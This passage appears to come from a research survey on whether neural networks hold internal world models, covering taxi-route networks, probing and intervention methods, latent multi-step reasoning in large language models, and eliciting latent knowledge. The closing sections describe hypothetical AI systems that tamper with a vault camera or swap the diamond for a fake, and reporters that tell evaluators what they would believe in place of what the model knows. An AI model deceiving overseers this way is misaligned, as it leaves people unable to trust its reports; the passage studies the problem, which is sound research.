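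The right signature weakened most in situations that were rare in training. The places in the map-drawing test were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination in 0.1% of positions in ordinary journeys, but in 5.4% of positions in the test. In a large new set of test journeys, 57% of those that left the map did so in that situation. Overall, 8.5% of test journeys included an illegal move. The table shows how these errors arose and how much the probability of an illegal move fell when Beckmann and colleagues removed the interfering activity.

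| State of the network just before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves | Reduction after removing interference |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with an overlapping signature is strongest | 25% | 80% |
| The right intersection is strongest, but others still affect the move | 24% | 90% |
| A wrong intersection with an almost unrelated signature is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up the journey is active, with strong interference | 16% | 74% |

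Most of the remaining illegal moves occurred because the network gave illegal moves a tiny probability and random sampling picked one.

The low compression score has a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. They could read the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures came later, during long continuations of the route. Moving only the destination farther away lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17.

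### What the bad journeys did show

A map drawn from a network's journeys can be wrong because the network has learned the wrong streets, or because it has learned the right streets but misjudges the taxi's position. The comparison with randomly altered journeys ruled out isolated errors, but not the possibility that the network places the taxi at the wrong intersection and then moves correctly from there. The incorrect map drawn from this network's journeys therefore did not show that it had learned the wrong streets. Its answer map, which turns positions into legal moves, was good. The errors came from its state map, which determines the position, and occurred mostly on unfamiliar journeys.

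The network still failed often even when the researchers supplied the true position from outside. Adding the right signature after every move raised the share of journeys without illegal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on a larger set of detours from 63% to 72%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69.

The two studies also apply different standards. Vafa and colleagues define success by behaviour. Under their definition, a network recovers a world if it allows exactly the sequences that the world allows, so the random-walk network fails regardless of what is inside it. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) concludes from the taxi study and related work that different tests for a world model can give different results.

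For the two shortest-route networks, the internal evidence agrees with the behavioural tests. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of the intersections in one network and 17.1% in the other, and their street probes were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. These two networks had also done worst on detours, so the behavioural tests ranked the three networks correctly, but they could not show which part had failed.

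A good score can also be misleading. Early in training, a smaller network already scored 0.40 on compression, although only 1.8% of its journeys stayed on the map. A network can treat two routes to the same place alike because it continues both wrongly.

### Information that is present and information that is used

The 2024 study had already found that a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the last layer with 91% to 99% accuracy, depending on the network. Vafa and colleagues did not take this as proof of a sound map, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also warns, with good reason, that probes may wrongly indicate one.

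While a network processes the question about Ann's mother, its activity contains some trace of the word "Ann". A sufficiently powerful probe could learn the family tree during its own training, turn "Ann" into "Ruth" and appear to find Ruth in the network. Untrained networks are a useful check, because anything a probe finds in them does not come from the network's training. In the taxi study, a weighted sum of the numbers in an intersection's signature explained 98.8% of the variation in latitude and longitude. The same method explained 53% and 47% in a network with random weights, so only the difference between the two results is evidence of what training added.

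A network may not use the information in its activity, even if training put it there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 built a rich catalogue of what networks' activity contains. They add that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information.

In one of the shortest-route networks, the method that read the taxi's position most accurately was not the best at changing it. A trained probe identified the taxi's intersection 92.3% of the time, while the simpler method of averages managed 53.9%. But when Beckmann and colleagues used the two methods to move the taxi's encoded position, the probe's directions worked in 20.5% of cases and the averages in 35.5%, compared with 2.5% when they changed nothing. A third method read the position correctly 69.6% of the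 time but moved it in only 4.5% of cases. A likely reason for the mismatch is that a probe picks up anything that distinguishes one intersection from another, including differences that the later layers don't use.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe can test the first condition, and an intervention can test the second. The taxi network's signatures also meet the third, since the network sometimes has the signature of the wrong intersection and makes a move that would have been legal there.

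In the usual intervention, the replacement activity comes from another run of the same network. If Dora's mother is Eve, who was born in Cork, a researcher can copy the pattern for Eve from the run on Dora's question into the run on Ann's, where it replaces the pattern for Ruth. The answer to Ann's question should then change from "Leeds" to "Cork". To test a whole algorithm, a researcher makes the same swaps in the algorithm and in the network. The share of swaps that lead both to the same answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Researchers commonly take a score near 100% as evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

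### Many explanations of one small network

Perfect scores would be more informative if only one explanation could achieve them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this was so on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first bit is 1 or only the second is. An explanation of the network has to identify both the steps and the units that carry them out.

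Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give every right answer when the rest is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its units as logical steps that fit the units' activity, and found 536 on average, or about 45,500 in total. In the other direction, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for units that responded to swaps as each algorithm predicts. Both algorithms got perfect scores, and their steps could be matched to the units in 159 ways.

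When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and units rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. A larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

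These numbers overstate the problem in some ways. Deleting the rest of the network shows that a circuit can produce the answers by itself, but in the intact network another part may produce them, or several parts may do so together. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so there are few inputs on which to test an interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. That fits the theoretical result that more tasks about the same world narrow down the possible states. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large networks has to show why.

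Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. One circuit may have just one unit fewer than another that works quite differently, which is a poor reason to believe the smaller one is right. Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that having several explanations is fine as long as each helps to predict or control the network. When we ask whether a network composes its answers, how much the ambiguity matters depends on which explanations survive. Both ways of building XOR go through intermediate steps, so we can conclude that the network composes without choosing between them. The problem would be much worse if a lookup table could pass as a network that composes.

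### When the translation does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that it can, if researchers may interpret the network's activity in any way they like. A variable in the algorithm, such as "mother", may be spread over many of the network's numbers. Before making a swap, researchers therefore apply a translation φ, a reversible function that rearranges the activity of a layer so that each variable has its own place. They then swap the part for the mother, apply the inverse φ⁻¹ and let the network continue.

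A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a network answers only two questions, "Where was Ann's mother born?" and "Where was Dora's mother born?" Its internal activity is a single number, 1 for Ann's question and 2 for Dora's, and a fixed rule turns that number into an answer. The rule also gives answers for 3 and 4, although neither question produces those numbers. The last two columns show two translations a researcher might choose.

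| Internal number | Question that produces it | Answer | First translation | Second translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann's | Leeds | mother Ruth, asked about Ann | 3 letters, asked about Ann |
| 2 | Dora's | Cork | mother Eve, asked about Dora | 4 letters, asked about Dora |
| 3 | none | Leeds | mother Ruth, asked about Dora | 3 letters, asked about Dora |
| 4 | none | Cork | mother Eve, asked about Ann | 4 letters, asked about Ann |

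To test whether the network finds the mother first, the researcher replaces Ruth with Eve in Ann's question. The number 1 translates to "mother Ruth, asked about Ann". The swap changes this to "mother Eve, asked about Ann", which translates back to 4, and the network answers "Cork". Putting Ruth into Dora's question gives 3 and the answer "Leeds". Every swap has the predicted effect, so the algorithm scores 100%.

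The second translation works just as well for an absurd algorithm that counts the letters in the person's name and answers "Leeds" for three and "Cork" for four. Nothing in the network is evidence for one over the other. The researcher got both perfect scores by checking which answers 3 and 4 lead to, then assigning each number to the combinations that needed its answer. The relabelling argument changed a model's states while keeping its answers the same, whereas here only the description of the network changes.

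The theorem says that such a translation exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with sentences.
2. Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

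The second condition lets us tell from the translation exactly which question the network is processing. The third ensures that there is always some activity, such as the numbers 3 and 4, that produces the answer the algorithm requires after a swap.

Sutter and colleagues also trained translations of varying complexity. In one task, the network receives four items and must determine whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two results are the same. With linear translations, which only take weighted sums of the activity, the scores for the obvious algorithm fell sharply in the third layer of a small trained network. With complex translations, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, but they were also above 80% on a network with random weights.

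Sutter and colleagues also studied language models, using the task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tried to match to the models first works out the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. Using complex translations, they matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size they tested. Untrained models cannot do the task, so they fail the fifth condition, and the theorem does not guarantee a match. The translation must have supplied the ability that the models lacked.

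A suitable translation may be hard to find even if it exists. One algorithm for the matching task keeps a copy of the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. Its scores stayed around 50%, apparently because the translations that Sutter and colleagues trained had too little capacity.

This leaves researchers with what the paper calls the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If they allow only linear translations, they may miss a state that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow any translation, they learn nothing from a perfect score.

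### Requiring the translation to work on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues use the same matching task to reply to the theorem, but they do not reject its conclusion outright. The obvious circuit checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the results. A rival circuit checks the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four items, so no part of it checks the second pair. Yet a researcher can always work out whether the second pair matches, because the pair matches exactly when the rival's two results agree. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, the second pair must match.

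With this translation, the rival counts as carrying out the obvious algorithm, but the interventions become odd. To change the result for the first pair and leave the second alone, a researcher has to rewire the part that computes the final answer so that it depends only on the last two items, because overwriting a value is not enough.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the rival carries out the algorithm in a minimal sense, since a researcher can still use the translation to control the rival, but they deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation of what the rival does. Researchers usually want an explanation to account for the answers they have already seen and to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. For example, a child who uses the obvious algorithm to solve the matching task with shapes and faces should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided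 she can tell up from down.

The two translations for Ann and Dora fail this test. Carl's mother, Joan, was born in Leeds, and his name has four letters, so the first algorithm predicts "Leeds" and the second predicts "Cork". But neither translation specifies what activity Carl's question should produce, so neither gives a reason to expect the network to follow the corresponding algorithm.

The requirement also helps detect complex translations that have learned too much. Sutter and colleagues tested a translation that scored well on new sentences with familiar names but poorly on sentences with unfamiliar ones. The test inputs therefore have to differ in a way that matters to the algorithm. An algorithm that depends only on the order of the names should work for any names.

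Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, combined interventions with a test on new inputs. They trained 45 tiny transformers, each on three groups of symbols. Each group had its own symbols for a cause and its two effects. In one group, for example, each effect matched its cause 80% of the time. For one of the groups, they never trained the network to predict the cause after it had seen both effects.

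The right predictions follow from Bayes' rule, which specifies how much evidence should change a belief. With 80% reliability, one effect makes the matching cause four times as likely as the other. Two effects that agree raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%, while two that disagree cancel out. On the withheld cases, the networks were less accurate than on familiar ones but much better than a random baseline. Mohammadpour and Franke also found an internal quantity that tracked the belief about the cause, and changing it shifted the networks' predictions as Bayes' rule requires. The rule determines what should happen after each change, so a researcher has less freedom to find a translation that merely fits.

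### What justifies a linear translation

One reason to require linear translations is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activity it receives. If a weighted sum can extract the mother's identity, the next layer can use it directly, whereas the network would first have to decode a more complicated code. Requiring linearity also rules out the translation that made the rival circuit look like the obvious one, because no weighted sum of two bits is always higher when they agree than when they differ.

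Past results also support the assumption that networks store variables linearly. Researchers have used linear translations to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and board games. Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that stored such a variable non-linearly. But most of these searches could only have found linear variables, so they provide little evidence about whether other kinds exist. Small recurrent networks, an older design, provide a counterexample. When researchers trained some to repeat sequences, the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as the size of the activity in that direction.

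Sutter and colleagues also found that, on the sentences about Juana and Kristi, the scores of linear translations rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, while the most complex translations scored almost perfectly from the start. They say that this inclines them towards linear translations, though they cannot justify this intuition formally. But linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

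Even a linear translation can be complex. A rotation of a layer with 1,600 values has nearly 1.3 million adjustable angles, enough to fit accidents of the data. Linearity is best treated as a hypothesis about how a particular network stores a particular variable. Requiring a translation to work on new inputs is better justified, because that requirement applies to any translation and follows from the purpose of an explanation. Neither restriction guarantees a unique interpretation. Méloux and colleagues used a simple method of interpreting circuits, dividing the activity of single units into ranges, and still found thousands of interpretations that fit.

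By these standards, the evidence that the network tracks the taxi's position is strong. The signatures are plain averages, and nobody adjusted them to make the edits succeed. The signatures identified the taxi's position on new journeys, and editing the encoded position changed the next move as predicted at nearly all the intersections tested.

The evidence about streets is weaker. In a smaller network with a different training method, the probes found the correct next intersection 94.8% of the time, but inserting a signature and a move put that intersection in the top five for only 17.5% of streets. In another network, the insertion test score fell from 59% to 32% late in training, while the probes' accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probes more, because the insertion test supplies only one past position and the network normally relies on several. That is reasonable,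 but it means the case for streets in these smaller networks depends mainly on evidence that the information is present in them.

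## Two-step questions put to large language models

The researchers who trained small networks on invented facts or taxi journeys knew exactly what was in the training data. Outsiders rarely know this about a large language model. A model that answers "Yoko Ono" to the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" may have first identified the performer as John Lennon and then retrieved the name of his spouse. But the question may also have been in its training text, since it appears in research papers about two-step questions. Even if it wasn't, articles about the song often mention Ono, so the model could have linked the title directly to her name.

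Two-step questions test whether a model can work out the intermediate fact internally only if it answers without writing out its reasoning. If a model first writes "The performer is John Lennon", it can read the name in its own text and has only a one-step question left. A correct answer then shows that it knows both facts, but not that it can identify Lennon internally and use that to reach the answer. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, sometimes where users can't see it, so testers have to switch this off and check that it stayed off.

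### The newest models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can answer questions with much longer chains of steps than its predecessors could. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 questions and puzzles and gave each one at least 20 times to Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. He told the models to give the final answer immediately. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens (the words and word pieces a model writes while reasoning) for any of the 540 answers from each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

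Four of the questions have the same answer. Each starts from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and the answer is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The questions differ only in how they identify the city. In the table, the inventor, the number of letters and the element each count as one step.

| How the question identifies the city | Steps | Astra | Sol |
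|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when it also had to supply Einstein's birthplace, which is a well-known fact. The length of the chain therefore seems to matter, as well as how obscure the facts are. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a guess among the seven matching elements would be right about one time in seven. Astra was right in 4 tries out of 20, which may be luck. Repeated tries at one question are also weak evidence about other questions of the same length.

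Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. He accepts that Astra may skip steps in some questions. One such question describes Japan's flag and asks, among other things, for the grain used to brew the national drink. Astra always answered it correctly, but a model could go from the country to the grain without identifying the drink.

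*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (CoT means "chain of thought", or written reasoning) tested Astra on 1,000 chained look-ups of up to ten steps. Astra got all of them right, while GPT-5.5 got 63%. But Astra solved only 31% of Sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, another number-grid puzzle, so its success with look-ups doesn't extend to all multi-step tasks.

Subramani suspects that Astra improved because it is a looped transformer. Passing through the same layers more than once would give it several chances to retrieve a fact, much as looping let small networks use one store of facts for both steps. He says OpenAI instead credits the model's greater intelligence, an explanation he finds unsatisfying. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calls the reports about Astra's architecture rumours, so the model may not be looped.

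Much smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. In the test, three sentences give people's birth years, three more state that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and a seventh asks for a year. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy, and no model reliably did better. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, by Yao, Du and colleagues, found that the training data required by small models trained from scratch grows exponentially with the number of steps.

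### Removing questions a model could have stored

One can test whether a model combines real facts by removing the questions it could have answered in other ways. This approach grew out of a search inside existing models for the bridge, the entity that links the two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They checked whether a model's internal activity pointed more strongly to Wonder when the prompt described him than when it described someone else, then looked for signs that the model used stored information about him to name his mother. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), the models identified the bridge, but the evidence for the second step was weaker.

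The same five researchers then built a stricter set of questions. They excluded any question whose first item and answer might have appeared together in the training data, which would rule out a question that starts from "Imagine" and has Yoko Ono as its answer. They also removed questions that a model might get right by guessing a common answer, and questions where part of a name gives the answer away, such as asking which city the University of Leeds is in.

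Researchers measured how often a model could combine two facts that it knew separately. The best models succeeded on 80% of the questions where the bridge, the item linking the two facts, was a country, but on only 5% of those where it was a year. An average over all types of question would have hidden this difference. A possible reason for it is that training text constantly uses countries as the starting point for other facts, such as a capital or a currency, whereas a year is more often the end of a fact. Small networks trained from scratch also did much better with bridges they had been trained to use.

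The filtering is imperfect because researchers can only exclude documents they can find, and nobody outside a company can search all the text its models were trained on. The filter may miss a rare page that mentions both ends of a chain.

### Facts that someone made up

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by teaching models invented facts. They made up 693 chains such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. For 450 chains, the training data included the two separate facts and the two-step question, answered both with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts and were then tested on the two-step question. Each question appeared in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the facts rather than particular sentences.

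Four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance otherwise. The two models that allowed a finer check gave the right city hardly more probability than a random city from the other answers, so the models weren't close to working out the answers.

The failures don't seem to come from the network storing facts in the wrong order, with Hay's birthplace in a layer it has already passed by the time it identifies Hay. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models should have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into Llama's early layers and the second facts into later ones to force the right order, but the model still failed. Rewarding the model for representing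 the bridge in a middle layer failed too, because it learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

Accuracy rose above zero when the two facts always appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as successful composition, which seems too generous. As they point out, training on such a document teaches the model to predict Showing from Russ directly, the same shortcut a model could learn from a newspaper that often mentions Ann and Leeds together. The models also had some success when both facts were in the prompt, among ten unrelated chains, but then they did not have to recall either fact from training.

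The strongest positive result came from questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. Seventeen small sets of facts linked invented people to real things, such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to Scala, her favourite programming language. Llama learned only these links and then had to answer questions such as who created her favourite language. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. If we ignore lucky guesses, it combined the facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it could recall both.

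No document could have linked an invented person to the creator of Scala, so neither memorisation nor an old association can explain these answers. A few questions may still have contained clues, since Virtanen is a Finnish surname and the paper mentions Finland as a country of birth. But a surname gives no hint about someone's favourite programming language.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the models fail with two invented facts because they learn Hay only as an answer in one fact and as a starting point in the other, and the two internal patterns may not match. Zhang and Chen found this mismatch in small networks, but it doesn't by itself explain why one real fact is enough, which Balesni and colleagues leave open. The order of the facts may matter. Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can compose two facts as long as one is real, but in their tests the invented fact always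 came first. Similarly, when He and colleagues taught looped networks new facts, the networks could use them straight away as first steps but not as second steps. A model already trained on many facts about Scala may have had plenty of practice at starting from it, but it has had almost none at starting from Hay.

### Real facts that nobody mentions together

Ryan Greenblatt's tests of January 2026, which Brauer and colleagues discuss, combined real facts in unlikely ways. One question asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but few writers would have had a reason to mention the two together. Other questions use a number to identify a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or an award winner by year. Some add a third step, such as finding the state's motto or the winner's birthday.

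Greenblatt also tried adding *filler*, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Filler contains no information, but a transformer performs calculations at every position in a text, so the extra positions allow more computation.

| Model | Two steps, no filler | Two steps, filler | Three steps, no filler | Three steps, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
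| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step questions right. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4, so newer models didn't always do better.

To limit guessing, Greenblatt used types of question with so many possible answers and bridges that always giving the most likely answer or bridge would be right less than 5% of the time. To limit memorisation, he chained together facts that had little to do with each other and avoided descriptions that work almost like names. For example, "the 17th US president" occurs so often beside "Andrew Johnson" that asking for the 17th president's birthday is practically a one-step question.

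Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single steps right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. Ignorance of the facts therefore doesn't explain the failures, at least for this model.

Gemini's scores are less certain than Claude's because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt used a prompt that discouraged reasoning and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning was returned with it. He thought there was a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the result. The near-chance scores on four-step questions support his view, since a model using hidden reasoning should have been able to answer those too.

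The questions are also fairly uniform. Most of the bridges are numbers, and training text contains many numbered lists of elements, states and prizewinners. A model could therefore be good at going from 86 to radon but unable to go from an obscure person to her birthplace. When Greenblatt used only better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two-step questions, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. A model's score on two-step questions thus depends heavily on which facts they use.

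### Looking for the bridge in large models

Brauer and colleagues looked for intermediate results in two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the models had to work out a name and then give one of its letters, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana, a state in India. Adding filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. The researchers used the logit lens to find the words that the models' internal activity pointed to most strongly during the filler.

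When the models answered correctly, the bridge (the right city or element) was among the top two words in 66.9% of cases for DeepSeek and 62.4% for Kimi. On all the tasks, when the answer was right but the bridge was missing from the top words, those words were usually something else from the same calculation or a number that was off by one. For example, a model might correctly add 35 to 77 even though the strongest reading for the 77 was 76.

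A wrong reading like this has at least three possible explanations. The model may have used the right bridge in a form the lens could not detect. It may have reached the answer by another route. Or it may have used the wrong bridge and got the right answer by luck, as when a model mistakes Ruth for Joan and still answers "Leeds" because both women were born there. The same ambiguity arises when a model writes out a wrong intermediate step before a right answer.

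Brauer and colleagues raised the success rate of their readings above 90% on the letter task by giving a list of the 50 strongest words to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asking what the first model had been thinking about. This makes the readings more useful for monitoring a model but weaker as evidence of the route it took, because Sonnet can guess what is missing from the list. In a task where DeepSeek added two recalled numbers, Sonnet identified both in 82.3% of cases. When the researchers replaced the two numbers in the list with random ones, Sonnet still identified both in 39.2% of cases, presumably from other words such as the names of elements. The top two numbers in DeepSeek's own list were both right in only 35.2%.

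When DeepSeek added two recalled numbers incorrectly, both numbers were often still readable but their sum was not, so it had evidently retrieved the facts and then failed to combine them. *Hopping Too Late* found a similar failure in two-step questions about people and places: models often identified the bridge but did not use it. Copying the bridge's internal pattern from a late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. A looped transformer would routinely do something like this, which gives some indirect support to Subramani's explanation of Astra.

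To test whether the models use what the lens finds, Brauer and colleagues paired questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" with others that added the same number to a different fact. They then copied the activity at the filler positions from the first question in each pair into the second. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among DeepSeek's candidates. In a task with two recalled numbers, nearly all of this effect came from the positions where the lens had found the relevant number, so the lens's readings reflected something the model used.

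The transplant fully switched the model's answer to the correct answer for the other question in only 13% of cases. The original question remained in the prompt, so the model could still take information from it directly.

The order in which items become readable is a less reliable guide. In the small networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on two-step facts, the bridge was clearly readable by the fifth layer, before the second step. But in large models answering longer questions, a later item in the chain can become readable before the bridge. That doesn't fit a simple picture of each layer completing one step and passing the result to the next.

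### From a score to a single answer

The rise from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro to Astra is good evidence that large models have become better at composing facts internally. The scores come from different sets of questions, so they don't measure how fast the models improved. Guessing can account for very little of the rise. If guesses are right at most 5% of the time, they contribute only about 2 of Gemini's 60 percentage points on two-step questions. Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain most of the rest, given how the questions were put together, and are even less likely to explain correct answers on the chains that Subramani had only just made up.

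None of this shows how a model reached a particular answer. If Gemini answers "radon", it may have combined the two facts or made a lucky guess. Newer models might also have stored the answer, because the Tesla question has been online since January 2026. Subramani left the correct answers out of the version of his results that he posted on a discussion site, to keep them out of future training data.

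A single answer can also have more than one cause. Balesni and colleagues cite a finding by Lindsey and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Haiku has real two-step circuits alongside shortcuts. Anthropic's swap of Texas for California inside Claude showed that the state mattered to the answer about Dallas, but it did not rule out a direct link between Dallas and Austin, which a different question about the two cities might depend on.

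## Models that report what they know or predict what a person would say

In all the tests so far, the experimenters knew the right answers, even when they withheld them from the model. People may also want to ask a model about things they can't check, such as whether a long program contains a well-hidden fault. They can train it on questions they can answer, but they can't tell whether it keeps answering the same way when they don't know the answer.

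In 2021, Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, described two ways a model could do well in such training. Under the *intended policy*, it answers from its own picture of the world. Under the *instrumental policy*, it gives whatever answer will score well, for example by predicting what a person would say. If people labelled every training question correctly, both policies answer them all correctly.

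Suppose a model is asked whether Ruth was born in Leeds and is given a scanned page from the parish register that lists Leeds as her birthplace. A person who reads the page is 95% sure she was born there. The model has processed thousands of registers and detects small irregularities in the handwriting that make a forgery much more likely. The intended policy, which reports what the model knows, answers no, while the instrumental policy, which predicts what a person would say, answers yes. The two policies agree on genuine pages and on forgeries crude enough for a person to spot.

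Christiano wrote both policies with the same answer map. Let o be the observation, here the scanned page, s a possible state of the world, and q the question. A person forms beliefs P(s | o), the probability of each state given the observation, and answers from those. A model that predicts the person's answer therefore computes

Answer(q, P(s | o)).

The model also has beliefs of its own, P′(s′ | o), about states s′ described in its own terms. These may concern pen strokes and have no single place for "forged". To answer honestly, the model needs a correspondence c that translates its states into the person's:

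Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | o))).

Both kinds of model are decomposed mappings with the same answer map. Each has a state map that assigns probabilities to many states instead of picking one. They differ only in whose beliefs the state map computes.

The instrumental policy is very different from a lookup table because it reasons about the world through a model of a person. It can handle held-out combinations and changed facts as well as the intended policy can, as long as a person would notice the change, so most of the earlier tests could not distinguish the two policies. Finding the forgery with a probe wouldn't distinguish them either, because the model may have that information and leave it out of its answer.

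### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. A *predictor* takes camera footage and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. It might find actions that replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture. The predictor had to take this tampering into account to predict the footage correctly, so information about the tampering is somewhere in its computation.

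To get at this information, the developers add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions. They train it on cases where people are confident about what happened. Two kinds of reporter would answer these cases correctly. The *direct translator* turns the predictor's state into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person would conclude. The table shows how each answers the question "Is the diamond still there?"

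| | Diamond safe | Stolen, and people can tell | Stolen, and people can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | No | Yes |

Only cases like those in the first two columns can have reliable labels. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator reproduces their mistake and scores better than the direct translator.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved general versions of both points. They count an answer as honest if the model considers it the most likely one, whether or not it is true. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that earns as much reward as possible will copy the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that copies the evaluator. Their example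 is a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels and then encounters faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The second theorem applies only to training methods that don't favour one model over another when both are equally capable. It shows that the copy is possible, but not that it is likely.

One remedy is to label cases that would fool an ordinary observer. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. A human operator exploits one and then labels the footage, while an observer checks three others and notices nothing. A reporter that copies this observer gets the case wrong. A reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, gets it right, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could help the operator learn more physics, but Christiano and colleagues point out that teaching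 people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

### Proposals and counterexamples

If both reporters fit the training data, something other than that data has to favour the honest one. Christiano and colleagues test each proposal by looking for a conceivable case, however unlikely, in which it would fail. Such a case shows that the proposal isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show how often the proposal would fail in practice.

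One proposal is to prefer simple reporters, because the human simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world, while the direct translator needs only rules for converting the predictor's terms into ours. But a model of people has a fixed size, and the conversion rules get longer as the predictor's terms become less like ours. A short rule can count the people in a room if the predictor tracks solid objects, but if it tracks atoms, the rule has to specify which arrangements of atoms are people, and simulating a human observer may eventually be simpler. A language model may not need to add a model of people, because it has already learned much about how people write and reason.

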